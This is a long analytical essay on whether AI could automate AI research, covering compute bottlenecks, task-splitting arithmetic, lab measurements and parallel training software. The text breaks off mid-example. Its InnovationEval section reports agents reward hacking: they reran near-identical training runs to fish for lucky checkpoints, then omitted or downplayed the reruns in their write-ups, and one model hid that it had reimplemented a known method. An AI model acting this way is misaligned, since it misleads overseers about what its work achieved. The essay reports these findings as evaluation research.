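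AI progress was similar on messier and cleaner tasks. Among tasks that take people less than an hour, success rates rose by 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 for both the messier half and the cleaner half. This is evidence against the idea that AI had stopped improving at messy work, at least when the work is only mildly messy. A steady gap between messy and clean tasks would delay automation, whereas a plateau on messy tasks could prevent it.

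Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that no model in METR's data scored above 30% on the messier half of the tasks, and suggests that this should have been the headline result because those tasks are the most realistic. But messier tasks also tend to be longer, so messiness explains only part of the low scores. All the models date from early 2025 or before.

The factors themselves are an imperfect measure. Kwa and colleagues chose them partly because they seemed to make tasks harder for the models of the time, which may exaggerate their effect and make them less relevant to later models. Tasks that are messy for people may also not be messy for AI. In one test, the researchers gave files meaningless names and said less about what to look for. People took 53 minutes instead of 24, but the success rate of OpenAI's o1 model rose from 34% to 50%. The original question referred to the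 "AR report", and o1 often searched for that name, which the file did not contain, but it searched more widely when the question left the name out.

### The CSET workshop

In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, held a workshop for people from frontier AI companies, government, academia and civil society. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include Newman and Greenblatt, describes the discussion.

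The participants broadly agreed that frontier companies already used their best models to build better ones and that extreme acceleration was possible enough to justify preparing for it. They disagreed about how likely it was. Those with strong views mostly expected either rapid progress to very advanced AI or slower progress that would level off much earlier. The report describes four ways in which automation could develop:

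- Explosion. AI does a growing share of the work, each improvement speeds up the next, and early bottlenecks soon disappear.
- Fizzle. AI does a growing share here too, but the work yields too little to keep progress accelerating.
- Amdahl's law. AI takes over some activities, such as writing code, but not others, such as devising new research programmes. The remaining human work limits the pace.
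- Expanding pie. People keep finding new kinds of contribution that AI cannot yet make. Progress may be very fast, but people remain central to it.

Toner and colleagues doubt that evidence could settle the matter in advance, because both sides can explain away results that don't fit their view. In mid-2025, for example, models struggled to use a mouse and keyboard. A sceptic could take this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while someone who expected fast progress could blame poor software tools. Similarly, one side can see the automation of more and more tasks as acceleration, while the other can reply that the easy tasks are being automated first.

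The participants still wanted better data, especially on how AI performs on very long tasks and messy ones, and how well it learns new facts and skills as it works. For AI research, the report sets out a ladder from engineering through running experiments and generating ideas to strategy and leadership. The time AI takes to climb from one rung to the next could help forecasters estimate when it will reach the top. When the report came out in January 2026, its authors knew of no benchmarks for the upper two rungs. They warned that clear evidence of progress there might appear only shortly before full automation.

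Other evidence would have to come from inside the companies. Staff continuing to find new tasks that AI could not do would support the expanding-pie view. A company that laid off junior engineers while hiring research scientists would probably expect to automate engineering first. The share of computing power spent on AI-designed experiments could show how far managers trust AI's research judgement. A faster fall in the compute needed to reach a given training loss would suggest that AI was speeding up overall progress, not just individual tasks.

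Little of this information is public. In September 2026 Chan and colleagues concluded from indirect evidence that hard-to-automate tasks would not necessarily rule out an intelligence explosion if AI took over research work fast enough. But they wrote that researchers lacked data on which tasks would stay hard to automate and how much those tasks would slow progress.

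## The view that scarce compute matters more than skill

On a third view, limited compute matters more than any gap in skill. Even if agents could do every task on Epoch AI's list, including the vague ones, their company would still have a limited number of chips for testing their ideas. A company that has enough chips for ten serious experiments a day would not learn much faster if its agents could propose ten thousand. Success on benchmark research tasks would then be a poor guide to how much agents speed up a company's research, because those tasks use too little chip time to reach the limit.

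### How companies spend their compute

AI companies use most of their model development compute before the final training run. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that final runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024. The shares at two smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, were 12.3% and 22.6%. The rest went to experiments of various sizes, synthetic data (training data that models generate) and models the companies never released.

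For OpenAI, the final runs cost about $500 million out of $5 billion. Epoch AI based the total on press reports of documents that OpenAI had shared with investors in September 2024, so the last quarter is a projection. It estimated the cost of the final runs from their likely size, assuming that GPT-4.5 used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. The percentages are shares of spending. Experiments' share of the computation is probably smaller, because they waste more chip time on failed jobs, debugging and waiting.

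At $2 per chip-hour and 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second per chip, a run of 10²⁶ operations costs roughly $140 million, and an experiment a hundredth of that size costs about $1.4 million. OpenAI's whole 2024 R&D compute budget would have paid for about ten of these smaller experiments a day. A RE-Bench attempt uses at most $130 of chip time. An agent that needs a hundred tries to find an improvement would therefore spend at most $13,000 on RE-Bench, but about $140 million if each try had to be a hundredth the size of the large run.

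Compute budgets are growing fast. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's projected R&D compute spending for 2025 at about $9 billion and reports that the company has committed to about $50 billion of compute for all purposes in 2026, roughly triple the 2025 total. However, if useful experiments need more compute as the largest models grow, a bigger budget may not buy many more experiments.

### A formula for labour and compute

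Economists describe how two inputs combine with a production function. The usual choice here has a constant elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, this time between research labour $L$ and research compute $K$:

$$F(K, L) = \left(\gamma K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + (1-\gamma) L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

$F$ is the effective amount of research, and $\gamma$ is the weight on compute. With equal weights and $\sigma = 0.5$, both exponents become −1 and the formula simplifies to

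$$F = \frac{1}{\dfrac{1}{2K} + \dfrac{1}{2L}} = \frac{2KL}{K+L}$$

If $K$ and $L$ both start at 1, so does $F$. Ten times as much labour raises $F$ to 1.82, and a hundred times as much raises it to 1.98. As $L$ grows without limit, $F$ approaches 2. Unlimited labour, however skilled, would only double the company's research output, the same gain as doubling both its staff and its chips.

The result depends heavily on the elasticity. With equal weights and fixed compute, output grows by these factors:

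| Elasticity $\sigma$ | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 16 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | No limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | No limit |

If the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour is below 1, the two are complements, and the supply of compute limits output however much labour is added. If it is above 1, they are substitutes, and enough labour can make up for a shortage of chips. A value slightly below 1 still implies a limit, but one so high that it would hardly matter in practice.

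The elasticity also affects whether AI progress could accelerate itself. If $\sigma$ is below 1 and compute is fixed, AI labour can produce explosive growth only if proportional improvements get easier to find as algorithms improve. In that case, a constant number of human researchers would eventually produce an explosion too. Whitfill and Wu (2025) consider this fairly implausible in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* Some models leave out the compute constraint. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, for instance, covers only how far AI labour can replace human labour, so its limits on speedup ignore any shortage of compute for experiments.

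### Two estimates that disagree

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure the elasticity from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They had 27 data points, each for one company in one year. A company that wants a given amount of research at the lowest cost will choose its compute and its headcount $H$ so that

$$\ln\frac{K}{H} = \sigma \ln\frac{w}{r} + \text{constant}$$

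where $w$ is the wage and $r$ the price of compute. If compute per employee rises steeply when compute becomes cheaper relative to wages, the two are good substitutes. The data gave $\sigma = 2.58$, well above 1.

The second version replaces compute with near-frontier experiments, measured as the number of training runs of the largest current size that the research compute could support. The reasoning is that experiments have to grow with the models they are meant to improve. The estimated elasticity was −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

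The two versions differ because they price the same compute spending differently. Wages fell as a share of research costs over the period. The first version uses the price of a unit of compute, which fell sharply, so companies seem to have used compute in place of people. The second uses the price of a near-frontier experiment, which rose faster than wages because models grew so fast. By that measure, companies spent a growing share of their money on something that was becoming more expensive, as if they couldn't do without it.

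Neither estimate is solid. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they set it at a third of training compute for every company and year, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. If the true fraction was constant, its size would not matter, but if it changed, both results could be biased. The second estimate is especially vulnerable because the assumption holds the number of near-frontier experiments constant. The assumption also puts training compute on both sides of the equation, so the estimate depends on how headcount moved with prices. The second version does have some evidence in its favour. If raw compute had been the right input, adding the size of the largest models should not have changed the first estimate, but it changed the estimate completely.

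### The slow-corporations thought experiment

With so little data, Greenblatt and Lifland tried a different approach in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (2025). They imagined three companies that have the same total compute but very different amounts of labour:

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to work | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
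| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | Median at a frontier company | Like a frontier company after rapid hiring | Like the world's 100 best |
| H100s | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total compute in H100-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

AutomatedCorp represents a company whose AI researchers think 50 times as fast as people, so they get 50 years of working time in each calendar year. SlowCorp is NormalCorp with far less labour. Most people would expect SlowCorp to achieve much less in its week than NormalCorp does in a year, and Greenblatt and Lifland guess that NormalCorp would match SlowCorp's progress in a tenth of the year or less. If losing that much labour cuts progress by a factor of ten, gaining at least as much should raise it by a similar factor. Greenblatt and Lifland expect AutomatedCorp to make algorithmic progress at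 least ten times as fast as NormalCorp, and probably about 20 times.

People who believe in a hard compute limit have to explain why the amount of labour would matter a great deal below today's level but hardly at all above it. One possible reason is that companies have already balanced their spending on labour and compute. Similarly, a wheat farmer with a sensible amount of water would lose most of the crop with a hundredth as much, but gain little from a hundred times as much. Greenblatt and Lifland doubt that this makes a big difference, because the compute used in AI research has grown more than ten-million-fold since AlexNet, an image-recognition model from 2012, without becoming useless for lack of people.

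A commenter on the essay raised a stronger objection, arguing that the scarce input was the number of near-frontier experiments, which had not grown ten-million-fold. On this account, no number of experiments on models the size of GPT-2 could have led to tool use or reasoning models, because such small models are too weak to give any signal. The reply was that AutomatedCorp could settle for training runs of about 10²⁵ operations and do many experiments close to that size. This might mean using a thousandth of the training compute, equivalent by the reply's estimate to losing a little over four years of algorithmic progress at the ordinary pace. A company working 20 times as fast would make that up in a few months.

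Another commenter questioned the comparison with SlowCorp, arguing that a company with 625,000 chips per employee would struggle partly because today's research methods assume a very different balance of people and chips. AutomatedCorp would have time to develop new methods, so SlowCorp's loss is a poor guide to AutomatedCorp's gain. The thought experiment therefore shifts the burden of explanation onto those who believe in a hard limit, but it doesn't measure the elasticity.

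### Getting more from the same chips

Skilled researchers can also run more experiments with the same compute by writing more efficient code, as the contributors to the nanoGPT speedrun did. In the worked example above, halving the compute each experiment needs has the same effect as doubling $K$, which raises the ceiling from 2 to 4. But Whitfill and Wu point out that better algorithms make both the experiments and the large run more productive. If a company uses the savings to build a more capable model and then needs experiments to match, it can run no more near-frontier experiments than before.

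Researchers could also stretch scarce compute by running smaller experiments. If they could extrapolate accurately from runs a thousandth of the full size, they could run a thousand experiments with the compute needed for one full-size run. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) tested several algorithms on nanoGPT models of two sizes and found that some important advances help even when compute is very limited. Examples are FlashAttention, a faster way to do one of a language model's main calculations, and rotary embeddings, which encode the positions of words. However, it classes the transformer, the design behind modern language models, among the advances that depend on large amounts of compute.

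This dependence on scale could make past progress a misleading guide to what agents would achieve with a fixed number of chips. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10²⁵ operations one year and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ the next. The old algorithms would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the second model, so the new ones seem 3.3 times as efficient. But with only 10²⁵ operations, the new algorithms might match what the old ones do with 2.5 × 10²⁵, which would make them only 2.5 times as efficient. Davidson thinks the real effect is small, because companies probably measure their progress every few months and compute does not grow much in between.

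Researchers can also choose better experiments. Epoch AI notes that a shortage of chips pushes smaller companies towards risky ideas that could save a lot of compute, and that DeepSeek has produced several influential techniques. But checking whether an idea works at scale still takes compute, which gives richer companies an advantage.

All of these are skills, so skill still matters when compute is scarce. Scarcity makes the ability to learn a lot from few experiments more valuable. Most benchmark research tasks test that ability badly because a failed attempt costs so little. METR's expenditure horizon tests it better because it charges agents for their experiments.

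Agents also use compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats compute for running agents, for experiments and for training as separate possible bottlenecks. AutomatedCorp is assumed to use a fifth of its chips to run its researchers, which leaves less compute for testing their ideas.

### Evidence from Anthropic

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published new information about the company's training in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) on 4 December. Radar Digital reports in *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. Kaplan attributes this to algorithmic progress, which he says has been so fast in recent years that it has dominated the growth in capabilities.

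*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, says the figure includes reinforcement learning. One commenter points out that "most" leaves room for the largest models, such as Mythos and Fable, to have used more.

Kaplan's statement weakens the idea that progress depends mainly on ever larger training runs. It does less to weaken the idea that experiments limit progress, because companies use experiments to find better algorithms. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the essay, reports Kaplan's remark that compute is still perhaps the most important resource in AI research, since experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all need a lot of it.

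Researchers also disagree about how much compute contributed to Anthropic's recent acceleration. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it and tentatively attributes about 80% of it to AI assistance, according to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. But training compute is only part of the total. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company with more productive researchers has a strong reason to buy them more compute for experiments, and that counting this extra compute brings AI's share below 50%. The calculation uses a formula from Greenblatt:

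$$\text{software progress} \propto \text{labour}^{0.55} \times \text{compute}^{0.45}$$

This is the case of $\sigma = 1$, in which limited compute slows progress but never stops it. Ten times the labour makes progress 3.5 times as fast if compute stays the same, and ten times as fast if compute also increases tenfold. *My picture of the present in AI*, a 2026 essay, applies similar reasoning to current tools. It estimates that AI makes engineering work 1.6 times as fast but overall AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast, partly because experiments need compute as well as labour.

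Better data on research compute would help settle the argument. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that AI companies regularly disclose how they divide their compute and that independent auditors check the figures. Their main aim is to slow AI development by moving compute to other uses, and they roughly estimate that capping capabilities research at 15% of compute from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. Data from a few years of disclosures would also replace the fixed one-third ratio that Whitfill and Wu had to assume.

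## Whether frontier work splits into benchmark-sized tasks

However many chips a company has, agents can take over a research project only if it is divided into pieces they can finish. A benchmark research task is already such a piece, but in a real project someone has to divide the work, check that the finished pieces work together, and decide what to do next based on the results.

If people have to split a project into tasks and combine the results, benchmark scores mainly show how useful agents are as assistants. If agents can do this themselves, the scores are a much better guide to how soon they could run whole projects. Some projects are hard to split in advance because the result of one experiment determines what the next should be. For others, writing exact instructions takes nearly as long as doing the work.

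In August 2026, The Decoder described several scientific software projects that followed the usual arrangement, in which people set the goals, success criteria and validation methods, and agents wrote the code. One researcher wanted GPT-5.5 to speed up hifiasm, a program that assembles a genome from many short fragments. Before giving the agent this problem, the researcher in effect turned it into a benchmark task by building a test setup with separate datasets for training and validation.

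A piece of work can also pass its own test and still not fit into the larger project. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), agents attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. They often wrote working code that nobody could easily use as it was, because of its quality, formatting or lack of tests. Those agents are long out of date, but an automatic score can still miss the work needed to fit a piece into the larger project.

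### Ten steps in a row

Suppose that a project has $n$ steps, that all of them must succeed, and that an agent succeeds at each with probability $p$, however the others went. The chance that the whole project succeeds is

$$P = p^n$$

If a project needs ten independent steps to succeed and an agent completes each with 90% probability, it completes the project about 35% of the time ($0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$). At 99% per step, it completes a ten-step project about 90% of the time, but a hundred-step project only about 37% of the time.

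The same arithmetic shows why METR's headline time horizon is a poor guide to how much work people can hand over. METR also publishes an 80% horizon, the task length at which a model should succeed 80% of the time. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* explains that both figures come from the same fitted curve and that the 80% horizon is always much shorter. Even an 80% success rate is too low for long chains, because ten steps at that rate all succeed only 11% of the time. An even chance of completing all ten requires 93% per step.

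Checking can change these results a great deal. Suppose that a check after each step catches a share $c$ of the failures and never rejects good work, and that the agent gets one more try whenever the check catches a failure. The chance of getting through a step becomes

$$p' = p + (1-p)\,c\,p$$

For a project of ten steps, the overall chance of success is then:

| Success per step | No check | Check catches half | Check catches 90% | Check catches all |
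|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11% | 28% | 56% | 66% |
| 90% | 35% | 57% | 83% | 90% |
| 95% | 60% | 77% | 93% | 98% |
| 99% | 90% | 95% | 99% | Over 99% |

More retries help little if the check is poor. With 90% success per step and a check that catches half of the failures, unlimited retries raise the overall success rate only from 57% to 58%, because the agent doesn't retry failures that the check misses. Benchmark tasks usually come with an automatic score, which is a very good check. The same agent could therefore do well on a chain of benchmark tasks and badly on a project where it has to judge its own results.

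The amount of work also depends on when a team can check it. A team that can check only the finished project needs almost three complete attempts on average, or about 29 steps in total, compared with about 11 steps if it can check each one perfectly. A company can make three attempts at a small experiment, but hardly ever at a large run.

Real steps are not independent, however. One mistake can spoil everything built on it, and an agent with a mistaken belief may repeat the same error on every retry. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) describes an example from mathematics. In October 2026, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after releasing a collection of results from an internal model, because a sign error had undermined an argument and work that depended on it.

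Agents can also notice and repair their own mistakes, which makes the simple formula too pessimistic. If a 30-minute task were just 15 two-minute tasks in a row, an agent that succeeded at 90% of the short tasks would complete only 21% of the long ones. Yet Fithian's reanalysis of METR's data found tasks of the two lengths almost equally hard for AI. The formula is therefore more useful for showing how much good checks help than for predicting success from the length of a task.

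### What OpenAI measured in September

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This definition leaves people to do most of the work of dividing research into tasks. OpenAI adds that people still set research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up a system.

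OpenAI used an AI system, which it calls an agentic classifier, to assess how often coding agents succeeded at tasks researchers had given them. The study grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would need and excluded those whose outcome the classifier could not determine. OpenAI also omitted any point with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users from its success-rate graph. "Researcher" here means anyone in the research organisation, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects.

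Success rates generally rose between January and July at several levels of difficulty. But over the latest six months, a person stepped in at least once to steer the agent in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

Dropping the uncertain outcomes probably matters, because tasks with clear outcomes, such as fixing a failing program, are also likely to be well specified. If vaguer tasks more often end without a clear result, the published rates are too high for delegated work as a whole. The study also couldn't include work that researchers never delegated because they expected agents to fail.

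OpenAI also sorted the agents' output by the six phases in Epoch AI's list. In January, code for research and infrastructure was the largest category. By August every category had grown, with notable increases in technical help and in monitoring runs, but high-level planning was still a minimal share. OpenAI measured output in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads or writes. Tokens are a poor measure of planning, because a decision to drop a project may take one sentence, while the code for the project could fill thousands of pages. The small share is consistent with OpenAI's statement that people set the direction, but it would also be small if agents made many of the decisions.

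### The November figures

OpenAI's second study, *The jagged frontier*, followed on 18 November. This time the main figures covered tasks that agents completed without anyone stepping in. Between March and October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

These rates are much lower than those on many benchmarks, but they rose quickly. They also don't fall with length as fast as the chain formula predicts. If a typical task in the longer group were two from the shorter group in a row, agents would have completed about 21% of the longer tasks in October, since $0.46^2 \approx 0.21$, but they completed 35%. Agents may be recovering from their mistakes, or researchers may be choosing long tasks more carefully than short ones.

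The success rate varied far more by kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 29% of those on building software environments, and 25% of those on inference and serving code. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes the agents as shaky at writing core code. If the outcomes were independent, agents would complete a project that needed one task of each kind without help only about 6% of the time, because the high success rate on monitoring can't make up for the low rates on the other two.

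The large differences also make the overall trend harder to interpret, because the mix of tasks changed between March and October. If researchers delegated only monitoring and inference work, and agents' success rates stayed at 79% and 25%, the overall rate would still rise from 36% to 52% if monitoring grew from a fifth of the tasks to half. These shares are invented, but the September study found that monitoring was one of the fastest-growing uses. The Rundown AI notes that better models and better choices about what to delegate could both explain the improvement.

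Better delegation is still useful, because it means researchers have become better at dividing their work into tasks, but it isn't evidence that agents could divide the work themselves.

OpenAI also interviewed staff and surveyed 101 people. According to The Rundown AI, interviewees criticised the agents' research judgement and complained about "AI slop". They credited people with the GPT-6 Astra ideas they discussed, but said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights about pretraining for the later GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas. These impressions come from inside the company that sells the agents, though they include criticism. They suggest that agents had begun to contribute to design as well as carry out other people's designs.

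In a hypothetical trade, the median survey respondent would have given up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. That is a large share, but it would leave most of the team in place.

By October, each researcher's agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per day. The median researcher's usage was worth $2,400 a day at list prices, and Udinmwen puts the heaviest users' at up to $23,000. Running time is not the same as useful work, but it limits how closely a researcher can supervise the agents. A researcher who spent eight hours only directing agents would have about 84 minutes per agent workday to give instructions, check the results and combine them.

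### How Anthropic arrived at 26%

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. These figures are shares of all such work, not only of the tasks that staff delegate. "Led" corresponds to level 4 on Epoch AI's scale, one step below full automation.

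IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains how Anthropic built the index. The company drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July work records, Slack messages, and other documents, and organised them into a tree of 542 categories, 378 of them at the most detailed level. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated the level of automation. The index weights the tasks by human working time.

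More than 90% of the work was at the level of AI "collaboration" or higher, and none was fully autonomous. The Rundown AI gives an example from Anthropic's post in which Claude diagnosed a broken pipeline, repaired it and tested the repair, then asked an engineer whether to deploy it.

Weighting by time is a sensible way to estimate how much labour AI could save, but it is less suitable for finding out who controls a project, because important decisions can take very little time. Choosing which recipe to scale up may determine what hundreds of people do afterwards, but if it takes a few hours a month, it barely affects the index. Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* distinguishes engineering, which includes writing code and overseeing training, from research, which includes such decisions. An average over both can rise substantially through gains in engineering alone.

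Another weakness is that one version of Claude rates another's work. Each category is also a piece of work, so the index captures the work of combining the pieces only where that has its own category. Anthropic plans to have outside evaluators monitor such measurements from within the company, which could correct errors in the ratings.

Anthropic's 26% is not comparable with OpenAI's 46%. OpenAI's figure is the share of delegated tasks of a certain length that succeeded without help. Anthropic's is the share of all research work, weighted by time, that Claude did mostly by itself under supervision. A company that delegated only a few easy tasks could score high on OpenAI's measure but would score low on Anthropic's.

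Outside evidence is limited. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to a summary on the website Globaia, METR concluded that the speedup came mainly from AI helping researchers. It also concluded that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers spoke of "signs of life". This is what one would expect if agents could do many of the individual tasks but people still did most of the work of dividing projects into tasks and combining the results.

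### InnovationEval

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) summarises the first results of InnovationEval, Epoch AI's test of whether an agent can discover a machine learning technique as good as one that people recently published. The agent has to handle the whole project without anyone dividing it into smaller tasks. It comes up with ideas, implements them, runs experiments, analyses the results and keeps going until it succeeds or gives up.

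The published technique was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a post-training method that gives a model feedback on an earlier attempt, then trains it so that its predictions without the feedback move closer to those it makes with it. The agents started from a strong existing method and had to invent a better one. Epoch AI chose a paper that the two main models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5, had never seen, and cut off their internet access so they couldn't look it up.

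Each model had 3,000 GPU-hours, which cost thousands of dollars. That is about 47 times the limit for a RE-Bench attempt, but a cluster of 32,000 chips would use it up in less than six minutes. The project was tiny by frontier standards and differed from an ordinary benchmark task mainly in being a whole piece of research, so the difficulties of working with thousands of chips can't explain a poor result.

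Epoch AI measured success as a share of SDPO's gain over the starting method, so 100% would match SDPO. On a generous assessment, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 35%, but its method made training much slower and was given more time than SDPO. With similar running times and only the parts of its method that followed the rules, it reached 15%. Even that improvement seems to have come from copying earlier methods the model had access to. Fable 5's technique gave no improvement.

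Both agents overstated their success. When they struggled to make progress, they repeated almost identical training runs and benefited from chance differences between them. This can make a useless method look good. If ten runs of the same method differ only by chance, the best will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean.

The transcripts show that both models recognised the reruns would inflate their scores. Fable 5 wrote that it was doing them "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (versions of the model saved at different points in training). In its final write-up, it mentioned the reruns only in passing and only for some measurements, while Sol left them out of its own. Both models also described their mechanisms at length, although the mechanisms did little, and barely acknowledged the existing work behind them. Owen and Bye think this was probably reward hacking,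 which means raising a score without doing what the score is supposed to measure. They leave open how much was intentional and how much was confusion.

In terms of the chain formula, the agents checked their own work poorly. They retried often, but used the retries to find a lucky result instead of a real improvement. A researcher would have had to examine each claim before building on it.

Newer models came out while Epoch AI was finishing the study, and their training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly reimplementing SDPO. Its description of its method never mentioned SDPO, although the model had searched the starting code for that name. Fable 5.1 also tried to implement SDPO but stopped after several disappointing experiments. In a separate test, Epoch AI gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of these attempts matched the original result,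 so a lack of ideas was not the only problem.

The test covers only one innovation, and a different paper might have suited the agents better. SDPO is also a published success, and a typical researcher with 3,000 GPU-hours might well fail to invent anything as good. So although the agents fell far short of one strong piece of human research, the test doesn't show how they compare with an average researcher on the same budget.

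### Success on the parts and failure on the whole

OpenAI's success rates and Epoch AI's result are easy to reconcile, because agents could be very useful on individual tasks and still almost never finish a project unaided. If a research project consisted of ten tasks, each with a 46% chance of success, an agent working alone would complete all ten less than once in 2,000 attempts. If it could retry each task without limit but noticed only half of its failures, its chance of completing all ten would still be only about 1%.

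But joining was probably not the whole difficulty in InnovationEval. Implementing a method from a paper is close to an ordinary benchmark research task, and agents fell short even when given the paper. Fable 5.1 failed in a different way. It had the right idea, SDPO, but abandoned it after drawing the wrong conclusion from early experiments. A researcher who knew that good methods often fail at first might have looked for a bug, and a single comment could have kept the agent from giving up on the method.

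Much therefore depends on how long interventions take. Suppose a task would take a person six hours, and the person can do other work while the agent runs. The person can get through 12 times as many tasks if directing and correcting the agent takes half an hour, but only twice as many if it takes three hours. OpenAI's finding that over half of the successful longer tasks needed at least one intervention is compatible with either case.

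A variant of InnovationEval could measure this directly by letting a researcher spend a fixed amount of time advising the agent. If an hour of advice brought the result close to SDPO's, the project could be split into small tasks with little human effort, and success on small tasks would be a good guide to what a company could achieve with a few people and many agents. If the researcher had to redesign the experiments and recheck every result, the agent would have saved little of the important work.

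## Whether agents can write software for training and serving across many chips

In OpenAI's November figures, agents completed without help only 25% of tasks on inference and serving code, one of their worst results. Such software is hard for people to write too, partly because it has to coordinate many chips, and code that works on one chip can fail on eight. Two benchmarks from 2026 test this skill directly. ParallelKernelBench uses short programs that pass data between chips, and InfraDev uses large changes to real training and serving software.

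### How many chips train one model

Training on a single chip repeats three steps. In the forward pass, the model processes a batch of text and makes predictions. The backward pass computes a gradient for every weight, and the optimizer uses the gradients to update the weights. Together, the weights, gradients and optimizer's records commonly take 16 bytes per weight, according to Hugging Face's *The Ultra-Scale Playbook*, an online guide to training on many chips. A model with 70 billion weights therefore needs 1,120 GB, the memory of 14 H100s, plus space for intermediate results.

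The simplest way to use more chips is data parallelism. Every chip has a full copy of the model and works on a different part of the batch. The copies have to stay identical, so before each update the $N$ chips average their gradients:

$$\bar{g} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i$$

Engineers call this operation an all-reduce. Each chip contributes its numbers and receives the combined result. Good software starts sending the gradients of the last layers while the chips are still computing those of earlier layers, so little time is wasted. If the model does not fit on one chip, each chip can store a share of the weights and fetch the rest just before it needs them. This increases communication by about half.

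Tensor parallelism splits the individual grids of weights. Suppose that a layer multiplies its input $X$ by a grid $W$. Two chips can each take half of the columns and place their results side by side, or each take half of the rows and add their results:

$$XW = \begin{bmatrix} XW_1 & XW_2 \end{bmatrix} \qquad \text{or} \qquad XW = X_1W_1 + X_2W_2$$

In tensor parallelism, chips have to exchange results inside every layer, and they often cannot continue until the exchange finishes. Engineers therefore usually keep it within one node, where connections are fastest. Hugging Face found that extending tensor parallelism from one node to two typically cut performance by around 43%.

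Pipeline parallelism gives each chip a few whole layers. Each chip passes its intermediate results to the next, which needs much less communication. But the later chips are idle at the start of a batch, and the earlier ones are idle at the end. Splitting the batch into $m$ smaller pieces reduces the idle time, which is $(p-1)/m$ of the working time with $p$ stages. With four stages, the idle time is 37.5% of the working time for eight pieces and about 9% for 32.

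Expert parallelism applies to mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many subnetworks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Different chips hold different experts, so tokens have to travel to the right chips and back. This traffic depends on the text and can be very uneven. DeepSeek-V3 limits the traffic by sending each token to at most four nodes.

Large runs combine these methods. A company could use 32,000 chips to run 250 copies of a model, each split into 16 pipeline stages with eight-way tensor parallelism in every stage. Each chip belongs to several groups, and the code has to send every value to the right group at the right time. In *Pre-Training LLMs on a Supercomputer*, a lecture at Argonne National Laboratory, Foreman (2026) says that data parallelism takes almost no extra work because the model does not change, while pipeline parallelism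 needs careful scheduling.

Communication between chips is also becoming a bigger part of the problem. *Can LLMs Write Fast Multi-GPU Kernels?* (Arora, 2026) reports that from Nvidia's A100 chip to its B200, computing speed rose 7.2-fold, while communication speed rose only threefold within a node and twofold between nodes.

### Right on one chip, wrong on eight

Suppose that eight chips compute gradients of 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 12, 14 and 16 for the same weight. The correct average is 9. One engineer makes each chip divide its gradient by the number of chips, expecting the all-reduce to add up the results. Another later changes the all-reduce so that it averages instead of adding. The code now divides by eight twice:

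$$\frac{1}{8}\sum_{i=1}^{8}\frac{g_i}{8} = \frac{\bar{g}}{8} = 1.125$$

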